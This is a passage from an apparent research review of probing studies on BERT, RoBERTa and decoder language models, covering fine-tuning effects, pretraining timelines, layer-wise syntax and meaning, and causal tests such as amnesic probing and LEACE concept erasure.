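Higher probing scores after fine-tuning also need careful interpretation. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned the models on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In the upper half of RoBERTa, accuracy on word order rose by 5.4 points when the probe read the opening marker, but by only 1.7 when it read the average of the sentence's vectors. Even with its larger gain, the marker did not significantly outperform the average of the original model's vectors. After fine-tuning, the marker in the last three layers also drew on more of the sentence's words. Much of the apparent gain in syntax probably arose because fine-tuning gathered existing information into the marker.

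*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) describes the changes to BERT's higher layers as slight and not arbitrary. Mosbach and colleagues' results suggest that this description doesn't fully apply to RoBERTa. They measured how well each fine-tuned model could still predict masked words with its original output layer. Both models got worse, but RoBERTa got much worse than BERT during the first pass through the fine-tuning data. Restoring the original top layers showed that most of the damage was in those layers. The same fine-tuning settings may move RoBERTa further from its starting point, which would also help explain its larger losses in probing.

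### When RoBERTa learns the information

Two studies of RoBERTa's pretraining measured when linguistic information becomes available. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) compared the released RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words, with 12 models trained on less data: three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They applied edge probing to each model and rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst was 0 and the best was 1.

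Syntactic tasks reach 90% of their possible improvement with about 10 million words, according to the fitted curves. Semantic tasks, which here include named entities, semantic roles and ordinary coreference, are still improving slightly after 100 million. Performance on the hard pronouns, which need common sense, improves clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Measuring codelengths instead of F1 gave a similar overall trend.

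However, reading syntax from the vectors is easier than getting the model to rate grammatical sentences as more probable. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models pairs of sentences that differ in one detail and checked which one each model rated higher. The table shows average accuracy for the three models of each size, where guessing would score 50%.

| What the pair tests | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 30 billion |
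|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of determiner and noun ("that chair", not "that chairs") | 60.6 | 90.7 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Agreement of subject and verb | 53.2 | 77.5 | 84.2 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| Limits on forming questions ("Which bikes is John fixing?", not "Which is John fixing bikes?") | 49.3 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 66.5 | 80.7 |

With 10 million words of pretraining data, the models have learned agreement between neighbouring words almost fully, but they still perform at chance when judging which questions are grammatical. Part of the early improvement may also come from model size. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021), which applied the structural probe to the same models, notes that the model trained on the smallest dataset was smaller than the others to prevent overfitting.

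Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, repeated RoBERTa-base's pretraining for 1 million updates and saved about 62 versions along the way. They used linear probes to test for parts of speech, short phrases, named entities and both dependency tasks. On average, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of the updates, with little variation between tasks. On most tests of factual knowledge and common sense, the model needed more than half of the updates to reach 97% of its best score. For sentiment, they fine-tuned 14 of the saved versions on SST-2, and a version from 32% of the way through pretraining reached 97% of the best accuracy.

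Zhang and colleagues' results show how much varied text RoBERTa needs, because a model trained on 10 million words reads the same text many times. Liu, Wang and colleagues' results instead show how long RoBERTa takes to learn when it keeps getting new text. After 20% of the updates, their model had processed up to 26 billion word pieces and was just over halfway through its first pass over the data.

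Neither study shows when the layers start to encode different information, because the probes in both use a learned mixture of all the layers. Zhang and colleagues find that syntax is learned slightly before semantics, and they compare this with the pipeline order of BERT's layers. But a model could learn syntax first and still make both available at the same layer.

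## Layer profiles in decoder language models

BERT and RoBERTa use context from both sides of a word. Most newer language models, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, are decoders, which use only the preceding context and are trained to predict the next word. Decoders should have layer profiles similar to BERT's if those profiles are typical of transformers in general, but may differ if the profiles depend on two-sided context or on training to fill in masked words.

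### What a decoder's vectors can contain

A decoder's layers work much like BERT's, except that a layer can mix in vectors only from earlier positions, so a word's vector can't reflect anything after the word. For example, "film" is a noun in "Film fans loved it" and a verb in "Film them quickly". Nothing comes before it in either sentence, so a decoder gives it the same vector in both at every layer, and no probe can tag it correctly in both from that vector alone.

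Liu, Gardner and colleagues gave the lack of access to later words as the main reason for the low tagging score of the OpenAI transformer, an early decoder. This restriction should lower scores less when a probe reads two words. In "a wonderful film", the vector for "film" can contain information about "wonderful", so a probe that reads both vectors may still find the link, even though the vector for "wonderful" contains nothing about "film".

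The choice of word piece also matters more in a decoder than in BERT. If a decoder splits "filmed" into "film" and "ed", only the vector for the last piece, "ed", can reflect the whole word.

The training task changes what the top layers have to produce, as the table shows for the start of "Mary praised Disney because it made a wonderful film". BERT predicts tokens only at the positions selected for training, so its column shows what it would predict if each position were selected.

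| Position | Words a decoder's vector can reflect | Correct prediction for a decoder | Correct prediction for BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | Mary | praised | Mary |
| praised | Mary, praised | Disney | praised |
| Disney | Mary, praised, Disney | because | Disney |

At each position, BERT's top layer predicts the word there, while a decoder's top layer predicts the next word. Information about the current word might therefore become harder to read towards the top of a decoder.

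### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked"), and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. The models include BERT-base, BERT-large and 21 decoders, among them GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The largest has about 8 billion parameters. The sentences came from treebanks in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a small neural network with 64 hidden units on the vector of the word's last subword token.

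Accuracy on lemmas was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the lowest layers and fell with depth in every model. In Turkish it fell from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian it stayed at 0.6 or above. The neural network probe lost less accuracy than the linear probe, so the upper layers still held some lemma information that the linear probe could not recover.

The fall can't be due to next-word prediction alone. DeBERTa-v3-large, which reads in both directions like BERT, had the steepest decline in English, from 0.9 to 0.3. Pythia, a decoder, kept relatively high accuracy in its deeper layers. Hewitt and colleagues' results for RoBERTa-base also suggested that words become harder to identify in the upper layers, so this seems to happen in both kinds of model.

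Li and Subramani also ran control tasks and found that selectivity on lemmas was close to zero, which they read as a sign that the probes memorised words. But selectivity would be low even if a layer identified every word perfectly, because predicting lemmas, like the control task, is largely a matter of memorising which label goes with which word. The lemma task is easier mainly because related forms such as "walk" and "walked" share a label.

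Inflection had a flat profile. Linear probes scored between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer in English, German, French and Russian, and between 0.85 and 0.92 in Turkish, where a word can take several endings in a row. The neural network did no better than the linear probe. Selectivity was roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the probes did much more than memorise arbitrary labels.

These scores agree with the finding that parts of speech stay readable through most of BERT's layers, but inflection is an easy test. The ending of "walked" nearly always shows that it is past tense, so a probe needs little context. Li and Subramani did not separately examine ambiguous forms, such as English "walk", which can be an infinitive or a present-tense verb. A profile for those forms would better show at which layers context takes effect.

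Decoders' lack of access to later words may also matter little for inflection. Li and Subramani cite a study of 42 languages by Acs and colleagues (2024), which found that the words before a target helped more than the words after it in predicting inflectional features. That study used multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which have access to the words on both sides.

In some of the 25 models, one or two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation between vectors in the middle layers, yet probes could still identify inflection there just as well. The directions in which vectors vary most are therefore a poor guide to what a trained probe can find, as the clustering of phrases in BERT also suggested.

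### The pipeline order in newer models

An October 2025 version of the same study, *Echoes of BERT*, had a wider scope. Li and Subramani probed eight tasks and concluded that newer models follow the order that Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT. Early layers captured parts of speech and dependencies, middle layers captured named entities and semantic roles, and later layers captured coreference and relations. They reported this order for BERT, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2.

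Li and Subramani's published version (ACL 2026) covers only word identity and inflection. Neither is a stage of the classical pipeline as Tenney and colleagues describe it, so this version neither confirms nor contradicts the eight-task result. That result is also open to the objection about context length that Slobodkin and colleagues raised for BERT.

The pattern is less clear in studies that probe one property at a time. Diego-Simón and colleagues' syntax probe performed best halfway up Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, while Popovič and Färber's entity-type probes mostly performed best between halfway and three quarters of the way up their decoders. Syntax peaks no later than entity types in these results, but the ranges meet at the halfway point. The studies used different models and probes, so they can't show how far apart the two tasks would be in a single decoder.

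Syntax can also appear in lower layers. Li and Subramani cite He and colleagues (2024), who used pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality and found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in its first third of layers. Telling a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one doesn't require a full syntax tree, which may explain some of the difference.

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) compares dependency trees in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B before and after adding syntactic structure to the models. The researchers trained a structural probe on every layer, using 3,000 trees from the Penn Treebank. Adding structure raised the share of correct links mainly in the lower and upper layers.

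The middle layers may have gained less because trees were already easy to recover from them. This would fit the peaks that Hewitt and Manning found a little past the middle of BERT. But the added component may also have changed the middle layers less, so the pattern of gains is only indirect evidence about the original models.

### Syntax and meaning without labelled trees

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) studies DeepSeek-V3, a decoder with 671 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as BERT-large. It compares whole sentences that share either a grammatical pattern or a meaning.

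For syntax, they used about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". For meaning, they paired each original sentence with a paraphrase, such as "The rules must be followed with care". Language models generated all the sentences, which were at most ten words long.

They measured similarity by comparing neighbours. For each sentence, they found its nearest neighbour among the originals and checked how close the partners of those two sentences were to each other. They then did the same in the other direction:

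similarity = 1 − (sum of ranks in both directions) / *N*²

Here *N* is the number of sentences, and a rank of 1 means the partners are also nearest neighbours. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 300 gives 1 − 2 × 300 / 2,000 = 0.7. Random pairing gives an average rank of about 1,000 and a similarity of 0.

When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last six tokens end to end in DeepSeek-V3, similarity between sentences with the same grammatical pattern was above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the vectors instead, which discards token order, lowered this similarity, but it stayed above 0.4. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it clearly fell only at the last layer. The model thus seems to keep information about a sentence's meaning almost to the end, although its top layers have to prepare the prediction of the next word.

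Acevedo and colleagues say their results partly confirm the pipeline order, since syntax is available early and meaning later. But syntax doesn't fade as meaning emerges. Their measure of syntax is also closer to tagging than to parsing, because two sentences can have the same sequence of tags but different trees. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last three words describe the eating, while in "I liked the twist in the plot" they describe the twist. Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of their tag patterns and found that most patterns had only one structure in practice. Even so, a layer can represent two sentences with the same tags similarly without linking the words within either sentence, and layer 0 already contains a good deal of information about each word's usual tag.

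The late rise of meaning may partly reflect which tokens Acevedo and colleagues used. For paraphrases, they took only the last three tokens, which in the example are roughly "observe the rules" and "followed with care". These phrases have no words in common, so their positions can represent the same meaning only after attention has brought in information from earlier in each sentence. BERT's opening marker had a similar delay in the word content task. Acevedo and colleagues instead suggest that the early layers process the surface form and the central layers combine the words into a meaning. Both explanations could hold.

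To separate the two kinds of information, they calculated two averages for each sentence. The syntactic average, *S*, comes from other sentences with the same tags, so that differences in meaning largely cancel out. The semantic average comes from translations of the sentence into six languages. They then removed the part of the sentence's vector *X* that lies along one of the averages:

*X* without *S* = *X* − [(*X* · *S*) / |*S*|²] *S*

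For example, if *X* = (3, 1) and *S* = (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and |*S*|² is 2, so the calculation subtracts (2, 2) from *X* and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to *S*.

The next table shows how this affected two tests. In one, a linear probe predicted a sentence's sequence of tags. In the other, the correct paraphrase had to be among the three sentences with the most similar vectors. Each score is from the best layer.

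| Part removed | Correct tag sequence | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Semantic average of another sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Syntactic average of another tag sequence | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The two kinds of information are easy to separate in these tests but harder to separate in the neighbour comparison, because removing the syntactic average also lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers. Removing the semantic average hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same tags. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends partly on syntax, for instance on a noun's position relative to the verb. If so, it is hard to see why removing the syntactic average would make paraphrases slightly easier to find.

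The syntactic average accounts for more of the vector than the semantic average in the early layers, and less in the central ones. Together they account for at most about 40% of a vector's squared length. In Pythia 6.9B, the syntactic share rose very early in training and the semantic share grew later, much as RoBERTa learned syntax before meaning.

Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B gave broadly the same results as DeepSeek-V3. In Gemma, though, the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier in the network and then dipped, so the depth at which meaning becomes prominent varies between decoders too.

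In *Layer by Layer* (2025), cited by Li and Subramani, Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers of modern models often give vectors that transfer better across tasks than the final layer's. This agrees with the middle-layer peaks in BERT, but a layer's usefulness across many tasks doesn't show the order in which information about each one becomes available.

### Parts of speech near the top of Llama 3

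If a decoder's top layers represented only the next word, a probe near the top should do poorly at tagging the current word's part of speech. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested layer 30 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, using an English treebank with 17 tags.

Bondielli and colleagues were mainly interested in how the layer represents the tags. They trained probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder and compared them with probes trained on the layer's original vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here 131,072. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can interpret, such as "verb".

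| Input to the probe | Accuracy | F1, averaged over tags |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Sparse features of layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Parts of speech are still readable at layer 30. This agrees with BERT-base, where tagging accuracy falls by less than a point between layers 6 and 12. Context adds only four points over layer 0. This gain may be small partly because Bondielli and colleagues used the vector of each word's first piece, which in a decoder can't reflect the rest of the word. Since they didn't probe the layers between 0 and 30, the peak may be higher than 0.92.

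Bondielli and colleagues found no single feature that corresponded to a part of speech. For each tag, they ranked the features that were evidence for it and kept the smallest group in which at least one feature was active on 95% of the words with that tag. The groups for closed classes such as determiners were smaller than those for nouns and verbs. They caution that a smaller group does not necessarily reflect a more abstract category, because a few features tied to particular words can cover a class with few members.

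Together the groups contained 498 features, 12% of which belonged to more than one tag. A probe using only these features reached an accuracy of 0.87 in cross-validation, almost the same as with all features. Replacing half of them with random ones cut accuracy to 0.69, and replacing all of them cut it to 0.24. Information about parts of speech is therefore concentrated in a small share of the features, but the groups overlap. For example, many adjective features are also active on nouns.

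When Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random tag, the probe's accuracy was 0.54 instead of 0.88. They conclude that word identity plays only a minor role. However, a probe on layer 0, which has no context, does as well as one on the sparse features, which weakens that conclusion. The random-tag control shows that memorising arbitrary tags can't fully explain the probe's accuracy, but the features may still mostly reflect each word's usual part of speech.

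### How much of the evidence is about decoders

Most of what researchers know about syntax in transformers comes from studies of BERT and its variants. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 58% of the results concern these models, including 30% for BERT itself. GPT-2 appears in 74 of the 337 articles reviewed, but no newer decoder appears in more than 17. English is the only language tested in 69% of the articles.

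Few studies allow a direct comparison between decoders and bidirectional models, which read text in both directions. By the review's count, 59% used only bidirectional models, 28% used only decoders and 13% used both. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, bidirectional models tend to beat decoders of similar size or with similar amounts of training data. But the studies tested only decoders above a billion parameters, so they don't show whether the advantage persists at that size.

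Probing became less common just as decoders became the main object of research. In the January 2026 version of their review, Graichen and colleagues count 24 probing studies of bidirectional models in 2022 and 9 in 2023. They connect the drop to growing awareness of the method's limits, following Belinkov's critique. Almost no studies of decoders use only probing, though many that intervene inside a decoder include a probe as one step.

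Coverage is uneven even among probing studies. *Holmes*, a benchmark that applies linear probes to frozen models, surveys more than 270 of them. Together, these studies covered over 200 tasks and 150 models, but they tested only three models on more than 20% of the tasks. Part-of-speech tagging was the only task they tested on more than 20% of the models. Few models therefore have layer profiles for every task in the pipeline.

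Graichen and colleagues found that the middle layers were the most common answer among 56 studies that report where probes for syntax do best. This supports the general pattern, but it isn't independent confirmation for decoders, because so much of the literature is about BERT. They also note that studies draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places, and that most describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers but not confined to them.

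Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with similar results across kinds of syntax. Tests of whether models assign higher probability to grammatical sentences show clear differences between kinds of syntax, with lower scores where syntax interacts with meaning. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compares the two methods on subject-verb agreement pairs, checking whether a probe recovered the link between subject and verb and whether the model assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the model. In more than 85% of BLiMP's sentence types, most models had largely overlapping probe scores for the pairs they got right and the pairs they got wrong.

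## Tests of what the model's own predictions use

Researchers have tested what BERT uses by changing information inside the network and observing its predictions. These experiments often point to different layers from the ones where probes score highest.

### Information that a model does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a model can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. They trained models on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but kept only pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it can't help with the judgement. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on equally many pairs from the full dataset. They repeated the experiment for singular subjects and again for singular objects, then probed the sentence vectors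 on text where the property does vary. The table gives the probe's accuracy for an LSTM that reads in both directions and averages its word vectors, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors that training started from. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, and accuracy was again almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

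They also built an artificial task in which a model only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random, and a probe could still tell whether a string contained it. Models with smaller vectors kept less of this useless information, so spare capacity may be one reason models encode it.

None of these models was a transformer. The design would also be hard to apply to BERT's pretraining, because almost any property of a sentence can help predict a missing word. Researchers instead remove the property they are testing from the trained BERT model.

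### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this for BERT-base in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the vectors of one layer.
2. Remove from every vector the part that lies along the classifier's weights.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier does at most one point better than always choosing the most common label.
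4. Run the rest of BERT on the altered vectors and check how often it still predicts the right word.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). When the classifier has a single row of weights, step 2 is the calculation Acevedo and colleagues used to remove a sentence's syntactic average, with the weights in place of the average. After step 2, the classifier gives every altered vector the same score. The procedure repeats because another classifier may still find the property along a different direction.

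Any damage to a vector might make BERT's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if removing it hurt predictions more than removing the random directions did. As a second control, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label information can explain the drop.

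The experiment covered visible words, which BERT only has to reproduce, and masked words, which it has to infer. Before any removal, BERT correctly predicts about 94% of the visible words and 57% of the masked ones. The table shows word prediction accuracy after removal from the last layer. The figures for "Directions" and "probe accuracy" are for masked words.

| Property | Directions | Probe accuracy | Masked, random removal | Masked, property removed | Visible, random removal | Visible, property removed |
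|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.19 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.32 | 24.69 | 6.01 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.40 | 54.55 | 33.28 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 95 | 90.68 | 56.88 | 48.39 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.53 | 57.46 | 56.89 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.21 | 57.27 | 56.19 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

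The clearest results are for the 12 coarse parts of speech and for named entities. Removing the directions that encode them lowers accuracy on masked words by 21 and 8 points more, respectively, than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries matter very little to the predictions at the last layer, although a probe finds them with about 85% accuracy. The masked test is uninformative for dependency labels because it removed 820 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, which left nothing useful whether the directions were chosen for the labels or at random.

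Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and how much removing that property harms the model's predictions. They tested only six properties, though, and the accuracies are hard to compare, because always answering "not a name" is 86% accurate on entities.

Removing part-of-speech information mainly affects function words. On masked words, accuracy falls from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT replaces "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "a" with "final" in another. Knowing the part of speech leaves only a few candidates for a missing determiner but thousands for a missing noun.

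### Where removal does the most harm

Elazar and colleagues then removed each property from one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. With masked words, prediction accuracy fell most when they removed coarse parts of speech around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. With visible words, removing parts of speech or entities had the largest effect at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 40.99 and 31.09 points more, respectively, than with the random control.

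The damage from removing part-of-speech information does not follow probe accuracy for either masked or visible words. For masked words, a probe identifies parts of speech most accurately near the top of BERT, but removing that information does the most damage at layer 3. For visible words, probe accuracy is over 80% at every layer, but removal does the most damage at layer 11.

The masked results partly fit the pipeline order, since parts of speech peak below the other properties. But parts of speech have a second peak at layer 12, and phrase boundaries, which belong to parsing, come after entities. The visible-word results put parts of speech at the opposite end of the network from the pipeline claim. Elazar and colleagues see the late effect for entities as agreeing with Tenney and colleagues, but the agreement is loose at best, because both of Tenney and colleagues' averages for entities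 lie well below the top layers.

A late peak may also arise because few layers remain to repair the damage. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from visible words and trained new probes on the later layers. These probes lost 6 to 13 points when the removal was at one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points when it was higher up. The later layers can rebuild the labels because INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read. This test could therefore miss important work done by an early layer.

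For masked words, by contrast, no probe on a later layer exceeds about 42% accuracy after tag information is removed at layer 2, compared with 32% for always choosing the most common tag. BERT seems unable to make up for the loss, which makes the early peak for masked words more convincing.

Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT’s Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, also found that the part of speech of a masked word settles in the early layers. Without training a probe or removing any information, they masked each of 55,590 words in a set of web reviews, passed the vector from every layer of BERT-base directly to the model's output layer, and compared the predicted word with the original.

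In the example "they fixed my ___ doors", the missing word is "garage". The top predictions are "own", "new" and "prison" at layer 3, and "car", "garage" and "front" at layer 12. Over the whole corpus, the expected layer is 3.68 for predicting a word with the right part of speech and 5.22 for predicting the right word. Proper nouns have the highest expected layers, at 6.68 and 8.05 respectively, compared with 2.16 and 3.11 for determiners.

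Part of this order is unavoidable, because a correct word normally has the correct part of speech too. Aoyama and Schneider also point out that only BERT's last layer feeds the output layer during training. A lower layer may hold the right information in a form that the output layer can't use.

### Removing less of the vector

The main objection to amnesic probing is that INLP removes far more than the property it targets. To erase 12 tags, it removes 240 directions, nearly a third of a vector's dimensions. The random control measures the harm from removing the same number of random directions, but the directions INLP picks may carry more information about other properties than random ones do.

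Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest change that is enough. A linear classifier's average score for a class is the same as its score for the class's average vector. If every class has the same average vector, the classifier can't separate the classes on average, and its expected training loss can be no lower than if it ignored the vectors. Belrose and colleagues proved that the reverse also holds, so erasing a property from a linear classifier's view means exactly making the class averages equal. Their formula does this in one step:

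*x*′ = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *m*)

Here *m* is the average of all the vectors. The matrix *W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. This change moves the vectors the least, in mean squared distance, of all the linear changes that make the averages equal, including those that also add a constant.

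The averages of 18 classes can differ in at most 17 directions, so LEACE removes 17 directions to erase 18 parts of speech. INLP had removed 360 directions after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always choosing the most common one.

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE and INLP to visible words in BERT-base, one layer at a time. Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE had only a mild effect on word prediction up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. INLP did the most damage at layer 6. Their random control removed only 18 directions, so it doesn't show how much of that damage was general rather than specific to losing part-of-speech information. Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the effect of a control of matching size, also found the largest effect at layer 11.

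The evidence for layer 11 is therefore fairly good for visible words, though the later layers' ability to repair early damage could still explain the result. Belrose and colleagues did not run the masked version, which is closer to BERT's pretraining task, so they did not test the peak near layer 3.

They also erased part-of-speech information from every layer in turn in two families of decoders, so that later layers couldn't rebuild it. Llama 7B then needed 1.73 bits to predict each byte of text, up from 0.69, while erasing random directions made no difference. Pythia 6.9B went from 0.64 bits per byte to 3.57. Predicting each token from its overall frequency takes only 2.66 bits per byte, so the procedure must have done more to Pythia than remove part-of-speech information.

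### Amnesic probing repeated with LEACE

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the last-layer experiment for three of the six properties. The table shows accuracy in predicting masked words, which was 56.98% before removal. Each random control removes as many directions as the method next to it.

| Property | INLP | Random control | LEACE | Random control |
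|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 16.96 | 9.24 | 48.20 | 56.54 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.94 | 4.67 | 37.60 | 56.58 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 33.29 | 54.29 | 50.44 | 56.74 |

For dependency labels and the 45 fine tags, INLP now does less harm than random removal, so by the method's own rule it gives no evidence that BERT uses them. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference from the original mostly to chance in how INLP trains its classifiers, which affects how many rounds it needs. LEACE gives a clear result for all three properties, and random removal of the same size has almost no effect.

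The effects therefore exist, despite the objection, which was right only about their size. Removing the 12 coarse tags with LEACE causes a drop 6 points larger than the control's, where Elazar and colleagues had found a difference of 21. Removing dependency labels causes a drop of 8 points, although the original masked experiment could show nothing about them. A simpler method, mean projection, had slightly larger effects than LEACE. It removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest.

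The replication leaves out named entities and phrase boundaries because Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data. They also say that INLP had given no clear results for either property. That is true of phrase boundaries, but in the original experiment, removing entity information clearly affected predictions for both masked and visible words. The evidence that BERT uses entity types therefore still rests on INLP.

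None of these experiments removes sentiment. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closest, using LEACE to erase three concepts, including negation, from each layer of BERT-base. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%. Erasing it at some other layers improved accuracy, so the results don't show clearly where the network represents negation.

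LEACE's guarantee also has limits. LEACE makes class averages equal, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that classes with equal averages can still differ in how a linear score ranks them. Suppose every noun scores 0, while two thirds of the verbs score −1 and the other third score 2. Both averages are 0, yet a random noun outranks a random verb two times out of three. BERT's later layers are non-linear and may be able to use such differences. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tries to remove non-linear information too, from frozen BERT-base and GPT-2 vectors, but its tests cover gender and race, not grammar.

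### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Word prediction usually depends on many properties. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that a model can solve only by using grammatical number. BERT needs the number of "boy" to rank "goes" above "go" in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". The researchers used INLP to remove number from BERT-base at one layer, either at the subject noun or at the masked verb, and measured how often BERT still ranked the correct form higher.

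Removing information about grammatical number at the noun makes BERT worse at predicting the masked verb only up to layer 8, while removing it at the verb's position does so only after layer 9. BERT must therefore have moved the information from the noun to the verb's position by about layer 8. Lasri and colleagues place the transfer between layers 3 and 8.

Ordinary probes would have given a less precise answer. At the noun, a linear probe reads number almost perfectly in every layer, including the top ones, where BERT's predictions no longer depend on the number information stored at the noun. At the masked verb, the probe's score rises through the first seven layers and then stays near its maximum. Removing the number information there at layer 7 still does no harm, presumably because the next layers can get it from the noun again. The agreement probe of Jawahar and colleagues also did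 best at layers 8 and 9, so probing and removal roughly agree on when the verb's position has the necessary information.

BERT also encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Directions learned from verbs had no effect when Lasri and colleagues removed them from the noun, and directions learned from nouns had little effect when removed from the masked verb. These results are also good evidence against the objection that INLP works by damaging vectors in general. If it did, removing directions learned from the wrong word class should have done harm too.

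They also blocked attention between positions. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the verb's position from attending to the noun in layers 6 to 10, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped every position from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. Much of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through other words, and a probe that reads only the noun and the verb would miss that route.

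### Changing BERT's reading of a sentence

Removing a property shows that it matters but not whether BERT uses it as grammar would predict. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, replaced one syntactic reading with another. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank can be "was" or "were". With "was", the sentence has two clauses and only the dog is falling, while with "were", "the boy and the dog" is one phrase and both are falling.

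Tucker and colleagues trained probes to predict distances in the dependency tree, some of them linear like Hewitt and Manning's and others with up to three layers. They then kept the probe fixed and adjusted BERT's vectors *h* in small steps until the probe produced the tree they wanted:

*h* ← *h* − *η* × (gradient of the probe's loss with respect to *h*)

Here *η* sets the step size. Finally, they ran the remaining layers of BERT-large on the adjusted vectors. If BERT uses the same information as the probe, the tree for one phrase should make "were" more likely and the tree for two clauses should make "was" more likely.

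With the three-layer probe, the two trees led to significantly different predictions when Tucker and colleagues made the change at any layer from 4 to 21 of 24. They got a similar result for layers 5 to 19 with sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the blank takes an adverb such as "suddenly" in one reading and a subject such as "she" in the other.

The second result is more convincing. In the first, the vectors' information about number may have changed along with the tree, because Diego-Simón and colleagues found that tree probes seem to rely partly on agreement. In the second, information about number doesn't help BERT choose between "suddenly" and "she". The wide range of layers also fits poorly with the idea that BERT parses only in a few middle layers.

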